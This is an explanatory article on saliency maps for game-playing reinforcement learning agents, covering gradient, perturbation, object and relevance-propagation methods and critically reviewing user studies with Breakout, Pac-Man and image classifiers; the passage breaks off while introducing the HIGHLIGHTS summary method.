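# User studies of saliency maps for deep reinforcement learning agents

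## What is a saliency map of a game-playing agent?

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the input of a neural network. It marks the parts of the input to which the network's output is most sensitive, under some chosen measure of sensitivity. Researchers first made these maps for image classifiers and later for agents, which are programs that choose actions in a game. In saliency research, the agent is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, meaning that it learns by trial and error from a numerical reward that measures how well it does. Its input is the game screen or board, so the map can highlight a ball, a ghost or a chess piece.

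Saliency maps are popular because a coloured game screen is easy to look at, while a trained network is a long list of numbers from which nobody can read a strategy. It is harder to establish whether people learn anything true from the maps. Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups tested this with tasks that ranged from spotting a badly trained agent to solving chess puzzles.

A saliency map can show the network's sensitivity accurately and still leave a viewer with a false account of how the agent plays. The map's accuracy is a matter of computation, and confirming it does not establish that the viewer's interpretation is true, which has to be checked separately.

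### An agent that plays from pixels

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and scores points for each brick broken. Besides launching the ball, the agent has three actions: left, stay and right. At each time step, it receives the current state (the screen image) and picks an action. It then receives the next image and a reward equal to the change in the score.

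Training pushes the agent towards actions that bring the most reward over time. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this total, the return, as

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau-t} r_\tau$$

where $r_\tau$ is the reward at step $\tau$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a point scored 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point scored at once.

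Three more terms describe what the network computes. The policy is the rule that turns the screen into an action, or into probabilities over the actions. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The value estimate $V(s)$ is the agent's estimate of the return if it follows its policy from state $s$, which amounts to the average of the Q-values weighted by the policy's probability of taking each action.

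Agents differ in which of these quantities they output. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs a Q-value for each action and takes the action with the highest one. An actor-critic agent outputs a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic). In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) studied actor-critic agents. Their network receives each frame as an 80 by 80 pixel grey image and passes it through four layers that pick out visual features. A memory layer then combines the result with information from earlier frames. The network ends with one unit for each action and one for the value estimate.

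The action units hold raw scores called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for left, stay and right become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every kind of saliency map starts from a logit, a Q-value or the value estimate and traces that output back to the screen. The choice of output matters more than is apparent from the finished picture.

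### Gradient saliency

The oldest method comes from image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the score that a classifier gives to a category and computed its derivative with respect to every pixel: how fast the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. For an agent, the Q-value of the chosen action takes the place of the category score:

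$$w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

Here $s_0$ is the current screen and $w$ holds one number per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each number and, for colour images, kept the largest value among the colour channels. The map is bright wherever a small change to a pixel would change the output a lot. Researchers also call it a Jacobian saliency map. It takes little computation because a single backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives.

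A derivative describes only how the output responds to tiny changes in the current screen, which can differ from how much each feature contributes to the output. Suppose an output is $3x_1 + x_2$, where the first pixel has the value 0.1 and the second the value 2. The derivatives are 3 and 1, so gradient saliency ranks the first pixel higher. But the second pixel contributes more, supplying 2 of the total output of 2.3, while the first supplies 0.3. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things, and a viewer who sees only a bright spot can't tell which one it reflects.

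Greydanus and colleagues made the more practical complaint that gradient maps of Atari agents tend to be scattered specks that people find hard to interpret. They argue that this happens because the pixel changes that alter the agent's output fastest can produce screens that would never occur in the game.

### Perturbation saliency: blur a region and compare

Their alternative is to remove a little information from one place and measure what happens to the output. The simplest way to do this is to paste a grey square over part of the image, but a grey square brings in colours and edges of its own. Greydanus and colleagues blur instead, though a blurred ball is also a picture that the game itself never draws. For a location $(i,j)$ in the current frame $I_t$ they compute

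$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1-M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

$A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame. $M(i,j)$ is a soft round mask, close to 1 at the chosen location and fading to 0 within some pixels of it, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The result is the original frame with one blurred spot. If the spot covers the ball, the network receives less precise information about the ball's position.

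The altered frame then goes through the network, and the saliency of the location is half the squared change in the logits:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ stands for the list of logits, $I_{1:t}$ for all frames up to now, and $I'_{1:t}$ for the same frames with the smudge in the last one. Repeating this across the screen fills in the map. To save time, Greydanus and colleagues computed one score for every patch of five pixels by five, which on their screen means 256 smudges per frame instead of 6,400.

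For the Breakout agent with logits of 2, 1 and 0, blurring the ball might lower the logit for left to 0.5 and leave the others unchanged.

| | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, sharp ball | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities, sharp ball | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Logits, blurred ball | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities, blurred ball | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

The saliency of the ball is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5^2 + 0 + 0) = 1.125$. The probability of going left falls from 0.67 to 0.31, and the preferred action changes from left to stay. Most viewers would take the bright spot on the ball to mean that the agent would act differently without a clear image of the ball, and in this case they would be right.

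The same formula can give a bright spot for other reasons. If the blur had raised the logit for left from 2 to 3.5, the score would again be 1.125, because squaring removes the direction of the change, even though the probability of going left would have risen to 0.90. If the blur had raised all three logits by 1.5, the score would be 3.375, three times as high, but the probabilities would not have changed, since the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A region can therefore be brighter than the ball on the map without having any effect on the play. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits over probabilities because the maps came out sharper, which is a reasonable ground, but the choice has this drawback.

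They also draw a second map, for the value estimate, with the score $\tfrac{1}{2}(V - V')^2$. If blurring some bricks lowers the estimate from 4 to 3, those bricks score 0.5. In their videos the policy map is blue and the value map is red, and the two often highlight different places. Strong Breakout agents tend to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so the ball bounces above the bricks and scores quickly. In one game the value map was nearly blank at first. Twenty frames later it lit up at the far left of the wall, where the tunnel would later be, and stayed lit for the next 70 frames.

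### Object saliency: remove a thing and compare

People describe games in terms of objects, and a smudge on a grid pays no attention to where an object begins and ends. Li and colleagues therefore mask whole objects. Their program finds the objects on the screen by comparing it with small stored pictures of each kind. It then paints over one object at a time with the background colour and records the change in the Q-value of the action that the agent chose:

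$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

where $s_o$ is the screen without the object. This difference keeps its sign. Suppose that the Q-value for going right in the maze game *Ms. Pac-Man* is 10 with a certain ghost on the screen and 14 without it. The ghost then scores −4, and Li and colleagues would call it a "bad" object, one whose removal improves the forecast. A pellet whose removal lowers the forecast has a positive score. The map shades each object accordingly, and since a screen holds few objects the computation is light.

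An object-based saliency map requires researchers to list the objects beforehand. Anything not on the list, such as a stray pixel, a background pattern or the layout of the walls, cannot appear on the map, however much the agent depends on it.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Another approach leaves the screen untouched and divides up the output itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and hand it back through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Their main constraint is conservation: the relevance in each layer must add up to the same total, so the scores of all the pixels add up to the output. Many rules satisfy that constraint. In a common one, each unit passes its relevance to the units below it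 in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the layer above.

Suppose a Q-value of 4 is the sum of 3 from one hidden unit and 1 from another, so the units receive relevance of 3 and 1. If two thirds of the first unit's input came from the ball and one third from the paddle, it passes relevance of 2 to the ball and 1 to the paddle. If all of the second unit's input came from the paddle, it passes its relevance of 1 to the paddle. The ball and paddle then have relevance of 2 each, which still adds up to 4.

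Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, stress that this method accounts for the output, while a gradient describes only its local variation. They applied it to Atari agents. In a pinball game, the heat maps ended up concentrated on a few high-scoring switches, with almost nothing on the flippers. The maps were a good hint about the agent's strategy, but the researchers needed recordings of its games to establish what it was doing. The agent brought the ball close to a switch and then nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely, so it never needed the flippers.

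There is no agreed classification of these methods. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts them into gradient, perturbation and relevance-propagation methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers papers up to 2024, counts 32 works on saliency maps for agents, of which 10 use perturbation and 7 use gradients. The other 15 rely mostly on attention mechanisms, which are modules built into the network that give some parts of the image more weight than others. These weights can serve as a saliency map.

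### One frame at a time

All of these maps are called local explanations because each concerns one output for one screen. A global explanation describes the whole policy. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) discusses one example, strategy summaries, which show an agent's behaviour in a few selected situations.

Viewers have to make the large inference from local maps to the agent's global strategy themselves, and their conclusions can depend heavily on which moment they see. With the Breakout agent that dug a tunnel, somebody who saw a map from just before the change would have had no reason to mention tunnels, while somebody who saw one from just after it might have concluded that the agent plays for the tunnel throughout. Greydanus and colleagues addressed this by making videos of whole games, three per agent at 2,000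 frames each. The videos give viewers far more evidence, but viewers then have to summarize thousands of maps in a sentence or two, with no rule for doing so.

### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

An image classifier's task is complete once it labels a photograph "robin". If the saliency map highlights the bird, most people will accept that as a sensible basis for the label. A game-playing agent's choice to move left, however, is one step in a longer course of play, and there is seldom an obvious right place for the map to highlight.

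The outputs of an agent are also harder to interpret. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that a Q-value mixes two things, how good the situation is and how good the action is in that situation. Imagine Q-values of 10, 9.8 and 9.7 for left, stay and right. Masking the ball lowers them to 4, 3.8 and 3.7. The object saliency of the ball for the action "left" is 6, a very large score, yet the agent prefers left in both cases and by the same margin. The ball matters to the forecast and, in this instance, has no bearing on the choice. A viewer who reads the map as "it went left because of the ball" has made a mistake that the map invites. (*Explain Your Move*, a 2019 paper on chess and other games, proposed a formula that favours effects specific to the chosen action.)

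In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish three things that one might want to explain about an agent: its behaviour (which action it takes), its outcomes (the reward it goes on to collect), and its predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier work often conflated the three and that earlier methods did not explain outcomes at all. By this division, a map of the logits concerns behaviour, and a map of Q-values or of the value estimate concerns predictions. Neither kind of map shows which features of the screen help the agent to score, which is often what people want to know.

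A Q-value combines all the rewards that may follow an action into one number, so a value of 5 could mean five points soon or a larger reward much later. Ruggeri and Russo (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, regard this loss of temporal detail as a key obstacle to interpretation, and their method forecasts the sequence of outcomes that follows an action. A saliency map of the Q-value lacks the same detail, so it can mark a ghost as important without showing when the ghost will matter.

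Saliency maps are also harder to interpret when an agent has memory, as many do. The method of Greydanus and colleagues blurs only the current frame and leaves the earlier ones intact. When they applied it to an agent that played Pong, the table-tennis game, the map highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle as the ball approached. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent, and had overfit to that opponent. They may be right, but an agent that had tracked the ball closely for the previous ten frames and remembered its course could produce the same map, because blurring the ball in the last frame would remove little information that wasn't already in memory. The map supports the claim that the agent's output was insensitive to the ball in that frame, but the claim of overfitting needs further evidence, such as a test against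 a changed opponent.

Greydanus and colleagues probed the agent's memory by shrinking its contents by one per cent and measuring the effect on the policy. The effect was greatest just before the ball met the paddle, but they noted that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Many interpretations of ordinary saliency maps would benefit from similar caution. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) criticised such interpretations as often subjective and impossible to falsify.

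### What a user study can measure

Saulières examined 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning, and only 55 included a user study. These studies can measure quite different things, and good results on one measure are weak evidence of good results on another.

Some studies ask people to choose the better of two agents. Guessing is right half the time, or less if "can't tell" is an option, so a score of 55 per cent from a small group is very weak evidence that participants did better than chance. The researchers also need an independent standard for which agent is better. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), a study with Pac-Man agents, used average performance. Two of its agents differed clearly in score (about 2,036 and 1,488 points) but barely in survival time (708 and 696 steps), so a participant who called them equal on survival would have been nearly right. People can often tell agents apart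 just by watching them play, so some participants must judge without the maps for comparison.

The most common objective test asks participants to predict the agent's next action, which is simple to score. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) warn in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the answer may be easy to guess. In a maze, a random guess is right one time in two at a junction with two open paths, and one time in three at a junction with three. Anyone who knows the rules will do better than that without a saliency map, by assuming that the agent heads for food and away from ghosts, so chance alone is too low a baseline.

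In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) tested object saliency maps using *Ms. Pac-Man*. All participants in the prediction task watched a short clip that stopped at a decision. Half then saw three frames of saliency maps and the other half saw the three matching screenshots, so the maps were compared with an ordinary view of the game. A separate task asked whether a set of maps belonged to the clip participants had just seen. Half of the 20 test items were true matches, so chance accuracy was 50 per cent. Success on this task would show that people can connect a map with a scene, but not that they understand the agent.

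Describing the agent's strategy comes closer to what researchers mean by a mental model, a person's understanding of how the agent works, but it is also the hardest measure to score. When participants tick items on a list, researchers can calculate what random ticking would score. *GANterfactual-RL* had people select the objects that mattered to each agent's strategy, and gave them the point for Pac-Man whether or not they selected it, because Pac-Man was the main source of information for every agent in the study. Researchers can't calculate a chance score for free descriptions. The closest equivalent is the score for a stock answer such as "it eats the dots and avoids the ghosts", which a person could write without having seen the agent. Researchers can use a comparison group to measure how often people give such an answer.

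A study can also give people a task, such as solving chess puzzles, and count how many they solve with the help of a map. This is the most practical of the tests. But Gyevnar and Towers note that people can complete such tasks without any explanation, so the number solved with maps is only informative when compared with the number solved without them. The chance of solving a puzzle by guessing depends on how many plausible moves the position offers and how well the participants play.

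Finally, researchers can ask people whether they were satisfied, or whether they feel that they understand the agent. Gyevnar and Towers accept that such ratings are informative about preferences, but object to treating them as evidence that an explanation works. A rating has no right answer, so it has no strict chance level. The midpoint of the scale is a poor substitute, because people may rate any colourful image favourably out of politeness. A better baseline would be the rating that people give to a meaningless map, such as one from a different moment of the game. If people like the meaningless map as much as the real one, their satisfaction has little to do with what the real map shows about the agent.

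## Can people spot an overfit agent with the help of a map?

An overfit agent scores well by relying on a feature that would not help it outside its training conditions. The problem doesn't show in its score and may not show in its play. A saliency map might reveal it by highlighting something that a competent player would have no reason to use. In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues tested this idea on agents they had deliberately made overfit.

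### The hint-pixel experiment

They took a strong "expert" agent and found the action it gave the highest probability in each frame. They then wrote that action into the frame as a pattern of pixel brightness at the top of the screen, with one position for each action. An agent that learned to read these "hint pixels" could copy the expert without finding the ball.

Greydanus and colleagues used supervised learning to train new agents to predict the expert's action from the marked frames, so these agents learned by imitation and not from reward. The overfit agents received true hints. The control agents saw random values in the same pixels, so they had to work out the expert's action from the game. By the end of training, at three million frames, every agent's average score matched or beat a human baseline. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play.

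The researchers could clearly tell the overfit agents from the control agents with their blur-based perturbation maps in all three games they tried. This is good evidence that the maps showed the networks' sensitivity correctly, since the researchers knew in advance which region mattered to the overfit agents. The control agents strengthen this evidence because their screens also had odd pixels at the top, so a method that simply marked anything unusual would have produced similar maps for both groups.

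### The survey of 31 students

Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University to test whether other people could use the maps. The students watched videos of one overfit agent and one control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each viewing, they answered several multiple-choice questions, including which agent had the more robust strategy.

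| Agent chosen as more robust | Plain video | Same video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% (11 students) | 58.1% (18) |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% (15) | 25.8% (8) |
| Can't tell | 16.1% (5) | 16.1% (5) |

On the plain videos, more students preferred the overfit agent, but guessing could easily produce a split of 15 to 11. With the maps, 18 of the 26 students who chose an agent chose the control agent. Guessing would produce a result that good only about 4 per cent of the time, so the students had probably learned something by the second viewing. However, a quarter of the students still thought the overfit agent was more robust.

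Participants also had to say which piece of visual information each agent mainly used. After watching the plain video, 67.7 per cent said that the overfit agent used the ball. After seeing the maps, coincidentally also 67.7 per cent named the hint pixels. Some still chose the ball, which was reasonable because the map highlighted both in some frames. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9 to 32.3 per cent. Greydanus and colleagues suggest this was because its maps highlighted the paddle, the ball and the bricks together.

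Students generally wrote that they had switched to the control agent after seeing the other one attend to "the green dots". But 21 students named the hint pixels and only 18 chose the control agent, so at least three saw what the overfit agent was using and did not conclude that the control agent was more robust. A map can show that an agent's output depends on some dots, but the viewer has to infer that the dots are not part of Breakout and that the agent might fail without them.

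That argument is very likely correct here, because the researchers built the agent to make it true, but they report no game in which they removed or scrambled the hints. The maps suggest that the overfit agent also responded to the ball at times, so it may have kept some ability to play without the hints. Giving it the control agent's random pixels would have shown how much ability it kept.

### Problems with the design

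All the students saw the plain videos first and the maps second. Their second answers therefore also drew on a second look at each agent and on the first round of questions, which had told them what to look for. The study had no comparison group that watched the plain videos twice, so we can't tell how many students would have changed their minds without the maps. Some students may also have guessed what the researchers expected, because seeing a clip again with a coloured overlay and being asked again is a fairly strong hint to change an answer that was only a guess.

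These problems affect the robustness question more than the question about visual information, because a second viewing of the plain video is very unlikely to have led 21 of 31 people to name the hint pixels.

Greydanus and colleagues did not report a significance test, and readers cannot run one from the published totals because the result depends on how many students switched in each direction. The control agent gained seven votes overall. If seven students switched to it and none switched away, the standard exact test for paired answers gives a p-value of about 0.016. If nine switched to it and two away, the p-value is about 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

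A larger sample would have fixed that, but would still have left the study with only one pair of agents. All 31 students judged the same two, so the percentages describe how people did on this comparison and can't be used to estimate how often maps would expose overfit agents in general.

The most serious limitation is the choice of shortcut. The hint pixels stayed in one place, were visible to anyone who looked, and had no role in the game. They also suited the saliency method, because blurring a small isolated patch destroys most of the information in it. Real shortcuts may have none of these properties.

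### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Researchers have used maps to find at least one natural shortcut and then confirmed it by experiment. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents trained on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with a reward for moving forward. Perturbation maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, along with clouds and background textures. The timer advances as the agent does, so it is a usable signal of progress. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could be trained to the same reward as one that saw the whole screen. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised performance on test levels by 10 per cent. Maps ought to be used this way, to suggest a hypothesis that is then tested. But a scoreboard, much like a row of hint pixels, sits in a fixed place and is plainly not part of the action.

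Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for less obvious faults. They read the maps themselves instead of recruiting participants. Their agents played *Breakout* and *Seaquest*, a game in which a submarine shoots fish, collects divers and has to surface for oxygen. They compared six gradient-based methods, found plain gradients too noisy, and preferred guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network.

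Two of their *Seaquest* agents stayed at one depth and shot left or right at whatever appeared there. On the maps, fish at that depth were bright and fish elsewhere were almost dark. Rosynski and colleagues concluded that the agents had memorized a routine and would do badly if, for example, the fish swam diagonally. They may well be right, but they did not test this by changing the fish's course. The maps are also compatible with agents that have not overfit, because a player who plans to stay at one depth can safely ignore fish that pass above and below. For one of the two agents, the policy gradients were too small to see, so the map they relied on reflected the value estimate rather than the choice of action.

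Other results from the same study show how easily a map could mislead a viewer. One agent's map highlighted the oxygen bar as the oxygen ran out, but that agent had never learned to surface. Rosynski and colleagues also expected methods designed to explain a particular action to highlight the fish that the submarine was chasing or avoiding, but they found no visible relationship between the highlighted areas and the agent's actions.

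Their best evidence for the maps concerns programming errors. One network scored more than 3,000 points, about as many as a comparable network, so its score gave no cause for concern. It computed Q-values from two branches, one for how good the situation was and one for how much better each action was than the others. The map for the situation branch was strong but chaotic, and this led the researchers to two mistakes in the code: a wrongly connected layer and a fault in how the branches were merged. Here the map prompted a suspicion that anyone could check by reading the code, which makes the finding much firmer than the one about fish. (They also disputed an earlier finding, from image classifiers, that guided backpropagation mostly traces edges. The dark fish support them, since an edge detector would have marked fish at every depth, but they did not repeat the original test, which scrambled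 the network's weights.)

Greydanus and colleagues had used their own maps in a similar way on agents that played badly. Several half-trained *Ms. Pac-Man* agents seemed to track the emptied corridors rather than the ghosts. The researchers then examined the rewards and noticed that the agent received no penalty for being caught by a ghost. In such cases, the poor score already shows that something is wrong, and the map helps narrow down the cause. An overfit agent is harder to spot because there is no poor score to signal a problem.

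Maps did not expose an example of overfitting in Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that choose actions using readable rules about objects and the distances between them. Their Pong agent's rules compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They found that the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99. An agent can therefore play well by copying the opponent.

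They then took ordinary neural-network agents trained on the standard game and made the opponent's paddle invisible without changing how the opponent played. The agents' scores fell to about the level of random play. Yet the saliency maps for these agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, as most people would hope. The maps may have been accurate, since they did mark the opponent, but they didn't show that the agent was using the opponent as a substitute for the ball. A viewer would naturally have assumed that the agent was watching the opponent in order to beat it. The result also lends some support to Greydanus and colleagues, who suspected that their own Pong agent had overfit to its opponent, although that agent's maps had looked quite different.

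Shortcuts of this kind seem to be common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they had trained on. People have no trouble with such changes, but the agents' performance fell sharply across several algorithms and network designs.

Adding up saliency over many frames may reveal more than looking at maps one by one. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports the share of saliency that fell on each kind of object in Breakout, for ten agents trained with each of four algorithms. Late in training, the bricks received about 60 per cent in agents trained with DQN and a close relative of it, and about 20 per cent in agents trained with two actor-critic algorithms. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN-type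 agents failed almost completely at some points in training, while the actor-critic agents were unaffected. Changing the score display and the wall, which cover a similar number of pixels, affected neither group. The totals therefore identified the fragile agents. A person probably would not have identified them from a single map, because bricks are a reasonable thing for a Breakout agent to respond to.

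### Unannounced shortcuts in image classifiers

The most direct test of whether people notice a shortcut without a warning used image classifiers rather than agents. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend for use) to 5 (definitely would). Some classifiers relied on an artificial signal the researchers added to the training images. Among participants not warned about such signals, the median rating for a flawed classifier was 4 without any explanation and 3 with saliency maps. The difference was statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so the maps made people less willing to recommend the classifier without leading them to reject it. A warning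 did not help participants who saw maps, whose median rating stayed at 3.

Adebayo and colleagues also measured how closely the maps matched an ideal map that marked only the added signal, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On hand X-rays, the scores were between 0.65 and 0.81 when the signal was a hospital tag, but 0.21 or lower when it was a blurred background. The maps could also raise false alarms. On dog photographs with a tag, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.76 for classifiers that did not, so someone relying on those maps would have suspected both kinds of classifier.

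Other classifier studies are more encouraging. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and found that saliency maps helped most consistently in tasks that involved spotting bugs or biases. In one of these studies, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), three kinds of map helped people predict the output of a biased classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves, but no method helped people understand a classifier's errors on a broad set of ordinary photographs. Müller also notes that professional developers may find one apparent fault in a few examples and stop looking for others. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds more directly to Adebayo and colleagues, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

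Two papers from 2025 rely less on people inspecting single images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* points out that even when a classifier uses a shortcut consistently, the map for any given image may not show it, so it summarises maps by image region. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* criticises most such analyses for assuming that humans can see the shortcut. Its method ranks image regions by importance across a whole dataset, then compares the tested classifier's ranking with those of two others, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspect attribute. The researcher still has to name that attribute in advance.

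## Can people predict or describe a Pac-Man agent better with a map?

Most agents, unlike an overfit one, have no known fault for a map to reveal, and people want to know more ordinary things, such as what the agent will do next or which objects its choices depend on. Two experiments with the maze game *Ms. Pac-Man*, published in 2018 and 2021, tested whether saliency maps help people answer such questions.

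The player steers Pac-Man through a maze, eating pellets for 10 points each and avoiding ghosts. A few power pills are worth 50 points each and briefly turn the ghosts blue. While they are blue, Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points or more. Occasionally a cherry worth 100 points moves through the maze. The game suits user studies because its rules are easy to teach and agents can play it in visibly different ways.

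### Matching a map to a scene

Iyer and colleagues recruited 40 people from the University of Pittsburgh and tested them in groups, showing clips on a projector and collecting answers on paper. The agent was a version of DQN that took as input the screen and extra layers marking the position of each kind of object. The study used object saliency maps, which shade each object by its effect on the agent's Q-value.

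The experiment first tested whether people could match saliency maps to a scene. Participants twice watched a five-second clip that ended just after Pac-Man made a decisive turn. They then saw three frames of saliency maps and judged whether the maps came from that clip. When the maps came from a different clip, Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so participants could not answer from its position alone.

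Participants were right 61.0 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. The standard deviation was 14 points, which puts the average of 40 people about five standard errors above chance. They could clearly do the task, but not well: they got about 12 items right out of 20. Accuracy rose from 56.5 per cent in the first half to 65.5 per cent in the second, so reading the maps probably takes practice. (The paper prints a p-value of 0.04 for this rise, but its t-value of 3.10 corresponds to about 0.004.)

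Iyer and colleagues also report a more favourable figure, an area of 0.81 under a receiver operating characteristic curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This figure pools all 40 answers to each item, so it measures the performance of the group rather than of its individual members. It means roughly that, if every true match is paired with every false one, the true match drew more "match" answers in 81 per cent of the pairs. Pooling cancels out individual errors, so a group can do well on a task at which a typical member is only a little better than chance.

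### Predicting the next move

The harder task used ten new clips, followed by saliency maps for half of the participants and screenshots for the other half. Everyone predicted which way Pac-Man would move next, choosing among the directions not blocked by walls. They also circled the objects they thought had influenced the move and explained their answer.

The map group predicted 58.0 per cent of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5 per cent, but the difference is not significant. Given 20 people in each group and the spread of scores in the paper, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the benefit of maps is about −6 to +9 percentage points. A large general benefit is therefore unlikely, but the experiment can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. If most of the clips offered only two directions, neither group did much better than guessing.

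Each group also lacked information that the other had. The maps showed objects as shaded shapes, so participants could see how strongly an object affected the Q-value but not clearly whether it was a cherry, a pellet or a ghost. The maps also left out the walls. The map group had to remember these details from the clip, while the screenshot group could see them. In practice, someone using a map would normally have a screenshot too.

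Iyer and colleagues took the equal scores as a sign that both views are valuable, since the groups had different information. The scores may also have been equal because everyone had just watched the same clip and based their predictions mostly on it. Testing a group that saw only the clip would have shown whether the extra frames improved predictions, and testing a group that saw both screenshots and maps would have shown whether having both works better than having either alone.

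Asking people to predict the agent's next move only makes sense as a test of understanding, assuming that people who understand an agent can tell what it will do. Nobody would need these maps to find out where Pac-Man is about to go, because the formula measures each object's effect on the Q-value of the action the agent has chosen, so a program has to know that action before it can draw the map.

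### The cherry or the pellets

Some clips were much easier than others for both groups (F(9,342) = 11.18, p < 0.001). Although the map and screenshot groups had nearly equal averages, the gap between them varied from clip to clip by more than chance would readily explain (F(9,342) = 2.72, p = 0.005). When Iyer and colleagues compared the groups on each clip separately, the screenshot group did better on clip 2 (p = 0.027), and the map group did better on clip 3 (p = 0.007) and clip 9 (p = 0.025).

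None of these three results is significant after correcting for ten comparisons, which lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. Still, three tests out of ten would rarely fall below 0.05 by chance alone. Together with the overall test, the results are fair evidence that maps helped on some clips and hurt on others, but weak evidence about which clips.

Iyer and colleagues discuss one example, clip 9, in detail. Pac-Man was moving down and could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. In the screenshot group, 15 of the 20 people predicted that it would turn left, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. This was a sensible guess, since a cherry is worth ten pellets. In the map group, 12 of the 20 correctly predicted that it would keep going down, and they circled the dark shapes below.

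This result is the experiment's strongest evidence for saliency maps. The people with screenshots seem to have assumed the agent would do what they would do, and the map may have stopped others from assuming the same. Iyer and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't know the rules and has only learned to maximize its reward, so its choices can differ from a person's even if they usually look alike.

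However, a correct prediction does not prove the explanation that comes with it. Iyer and colleagues write that the agent went down to get the pellets. The map shows that the Q-value for going down depended on the pellets, but the Q-value for turning left may have depended on them just as much. To test the explanation, the researchers could have removed the pellets from the game and watched where the agent went. They also chose this clip for discussion after seeing the results, so it illustrates how a map can help but is little evidence of how often maps do.

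Iyer and colleagues thought the map group might have done better with more training and without the constraints of group testing. They also suggested finding out in advance which situations people misjudge from screenshots, and using the maps in those situations. If a map's value depends so much on the moment, the result depends on which moments are chosen, and ten clips are too few to show how.

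### Choosing which moments to show

In a strategy summary, an algorithm selects the moments and the viewer sees them as a short video. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare it to the videos that sports scouts use to judge a player without sitting through whole matches. Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, selects moments when the agent's choice makes a large difference to the reward it expects. It defines the importance of a state as

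$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

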